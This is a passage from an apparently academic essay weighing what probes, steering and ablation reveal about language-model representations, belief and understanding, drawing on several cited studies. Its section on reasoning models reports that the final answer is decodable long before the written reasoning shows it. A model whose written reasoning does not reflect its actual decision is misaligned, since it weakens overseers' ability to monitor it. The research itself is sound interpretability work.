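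The activations had 8,192 numbers and there were only 100 examples, so the probe could fit any labels. Jalal-Kamali used nested cross-validation and reran the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. Accuracy was averaged over the two categories, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.63 at the first layer and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, where none of the shuffled runs did as well.

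The probe might have been detecting only that some requests were vague, which any model's representations could encode. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. This probe's accuracy was 0.72, about three-fifths of the way from guessing to the accuracy of the larger model's probe. The remaining gap of about 14 points may be specific to the larger model's decision, or the larger model may represent the request in more detail. Another model of similar size would have been a better control. With 100 requests, each accuracy has a standard error of 3 to 5 points.

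The interventions provide evidence that is unavailable from comparing the probes. Jalal-Kamali calculated a direction at layer 40 from 50 of the requests, then added it at every token while the model answered the other 50.

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The steady rise is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. However, the largest pushes are extreme, since α = 12 adds a vector about as long as the typical activation at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. The answers stayed fluent even then, but the model may never reach such activations on its own. The smaller pushes also changed the rate, and they are closer to normal conditions.

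Removing the direction at all 80 layers avoids this problem. It reduced requests for clarification from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 requests in the two tests. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on one favorable sample.

The random direction is a fairly weak control. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation of length 12.1 typically has a component of only about 12.1/√8,192 = 0.13 along a random direction, so removing that component changes the activation very little. Removing it still altered the wording of most answers, but a stricter test would remove a direction that is unrelated to clarification and along which activations vary just as much. Jalal-Kamali reports the random comparison only for removal, not for addition.

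### What an intervention leaves open

These results show that the direction affects whether Llama asks for clarification, but not what the direction represents. It could represent uncertainty about what the user wants, discomfort with the request's premise, or a general tendency to reply with a question. Steering toward any of these would produce more clarifying questions. Testing the direction on vague but innocent requests, and on clear but objectionable ones, would help distinguish these possibilities.

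They also do not show that the model uses the information the way the probe does. The direction came from a difference between averages, while the probe was a logistic regression, and these two methods can give very different directions. A related method that fits a direction by regression separated the test requests about as well, but the directions it found in the two halves of the data had a similarity of only 0.29.

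Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may change several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. They accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism. In Llama, nine and five requests for clarification remained after the removal, so something else also contributes to them. The study also does not trace how earlier layers compute the direction or how later layers turn it into a question.

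### The case for a generous reading

In their review *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and correctly classified 94% of a test set of true and false statements. They conclude that the model's early to middle layers determine whether a statement is true, and that a wrong answer does not always mean the model could not tell. Other evidence supports the last point. For example, the small model answered YES to every logic problem, although valid and invalid conclusions could be told apart from its activations.

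Keller and Eisenmann also reply to two common arguments against understanding in language models. The first is that a model trained only to predict the next word can't be doing anything sophisticated. They answer that a simple goal can lead to complex means, as survival and reproduction led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. The second argument treats understanding as all or nothing, so that one failure disproves it. In a test of whether a model can track what people believe, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed the original version but failed when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text said explicitly that the character could see inside.

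Both replies are sound, but they show only that understanding is possible, not that a given probe has found it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues. It splits the probe's direction into simpler features, removes sets of them, and checks whether the model's true-or-false answers change. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected the answers. Removing features chosen for both their closeness and how strongly they were active changed 17.6% of the answers, almost three times as many as choosing by closeness alone. The probe is therefore useful for suggesting where to look, but its weights do not identify what the model relies on.

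The dispute also depends on what "understanding" means. Keller and Eisenmann cite a framework that separates accounts based on ability from accounts based on internal models. If understanding is the ability to perform well on varied tasks, researchers can test it from behaviour alone, and probes are irrelevant. If it requires a suitable internal representation, probes are relevant, but researchers need to say what makes a representation suitable.

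### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein do this for belief. They propose four requirements that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as common facts.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and meaning. If the model rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false and give paraphrases the same rating.
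- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

No single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy, but the probes failed on negation. Burns and colleagues trained probes for coherence without any truth labels. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was fragile too, because many other properties are coherent in the same way. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation. On uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found different directions for positive and negative statements about the same cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite as weak evidence against a single truth direction.

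Whether the model uses what a probe decodes is the hardest thing to test. With grammar, researchers can predict what a change should do. If they change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The effect of a belief is harder to predict because it can show up in many kinds of output and depends on what the speaker is trying to do. For example, an honest person and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth, but they say different things.

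Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test with the example of asking a model what to take on a rainy walk. Suppose researchers find the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the representation as a belief. This is stronger evidence than a changed answer to a true-or-false question, because the model wasn't asked whether the statement is true.

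There is evidence that Llama uses its clarification direction, but only for one behaviour and one kind of request. Jalal-Kamali did not aim to show understanding, and the results would not support that claim without tests on other tasks and wordings. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are also partly practical. They include uniformity because a representation that changed with every subject would be of little use to people trying to read it. A model could track the truth using different representations for different subjects and fail that requirement.

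### When a probe finds nothing

A model can use information that a linear probe on one token misses, because the layers above the probe can combine several tokens and compute nonlinear functions. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance is therefore too strong.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained probes to predict from part of the reasoning which of four options the model would finally choose. Linear probes on single tokens scored close to chance at every layer and position, but attention probes succeeded on the same activations. The answer was apparently readable at only some tokens.

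On easier questions, the attention probes could predict the model's final choice long before another language model could tell from the written reasoning. Linear probes alone would not have revealed this. The researchers also checked without a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer immediately. On these questions, the model could often already give the answer it would have reached.

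Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations would produce a correct answer when copied into another run, and on one task it failed. When they used the same activations to build a separate direction for each question, and turned the last activation of the prompt towards it, accuracy on that task rose from 56% to 86%. The successful and unsuccessful activations therefore differed within each question, although the probe had found no boundary that worked across questions.

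This does not show that the model already had the right answers, because the researchers identified successful activations by comparing the resulting answers with the correct ones. Each direction therefore contained information about the correct answer to its own question. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the benefit disappeared, and mean accuracy over 25 tasks was 50%, compared with 52% without intervention. An intervention can thus add information that the model would not have used, or even found, by itself.

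A failed probe is stronger evidence that a representation lacks a property if other kinds of readout also fail and the same probe, trained with the same number of labels, passes a positive control. Even then, it supports only the claim that these probes could not decode the property.

### What successful fine-tuning shows

When a fine-tuned model classifies texts correctly, its behaviour must depend on the property or on something that accompanies it, because the classification is its behaviour. But this does not show whether the original model already represented the property or held only the information from which fine-tuning built a new feature.

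Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning does not always settle this. Barez and colleagues describe methods that break the activations of both models into features to find those that exist only in the fine-tuned model. But fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating each apparently new feature as a hypothesis.

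Successful fine-tuning does show how easily the original model can learn a task. Mao and colleagues call this reachability, the performance that a model can reach with a stated kind and amount of training. They compared two versions of OLMo saved at different points in pretraining, each of which solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same further training, which rewarded correct answers, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. The versions therefore differed in some way that their initial scores did not show, but the result does not establish whether the better one already had a hidden ability or just acquired it faster.

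To reduce this ambiguity, Mao and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement can't come from learning the answers through the rewards. In one experiment, they compared a version of OLMo from the end of its main pretraining with one from slightly later, when training had moved to more specialised data. They trained both on the same written solutions with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the solutions, the earlier one improved by an average of 2.9 percentage points over 16 runs and the later one by 13.7.

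The paper's most striking figures come from its best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80%. These figures overstate what random rewards can do, because a researcher needs the correct answers to know which run was best. The paper defines reachability using the expected result, which the averages estimate better than the best runs do.

A researcher who wants to know what the original model represented should train a probe on it before any fine-tuning. If the probe is accurate and text baselines are not, fine-tuning did not create the information. If the probe fails but the fine-tuned model succeeds, fine-tuning may have created the information, or the original model may have represented it in a form the probe could not decode. Both explanations remain possible for the frozen DNA models that scored poorly on splice sites.
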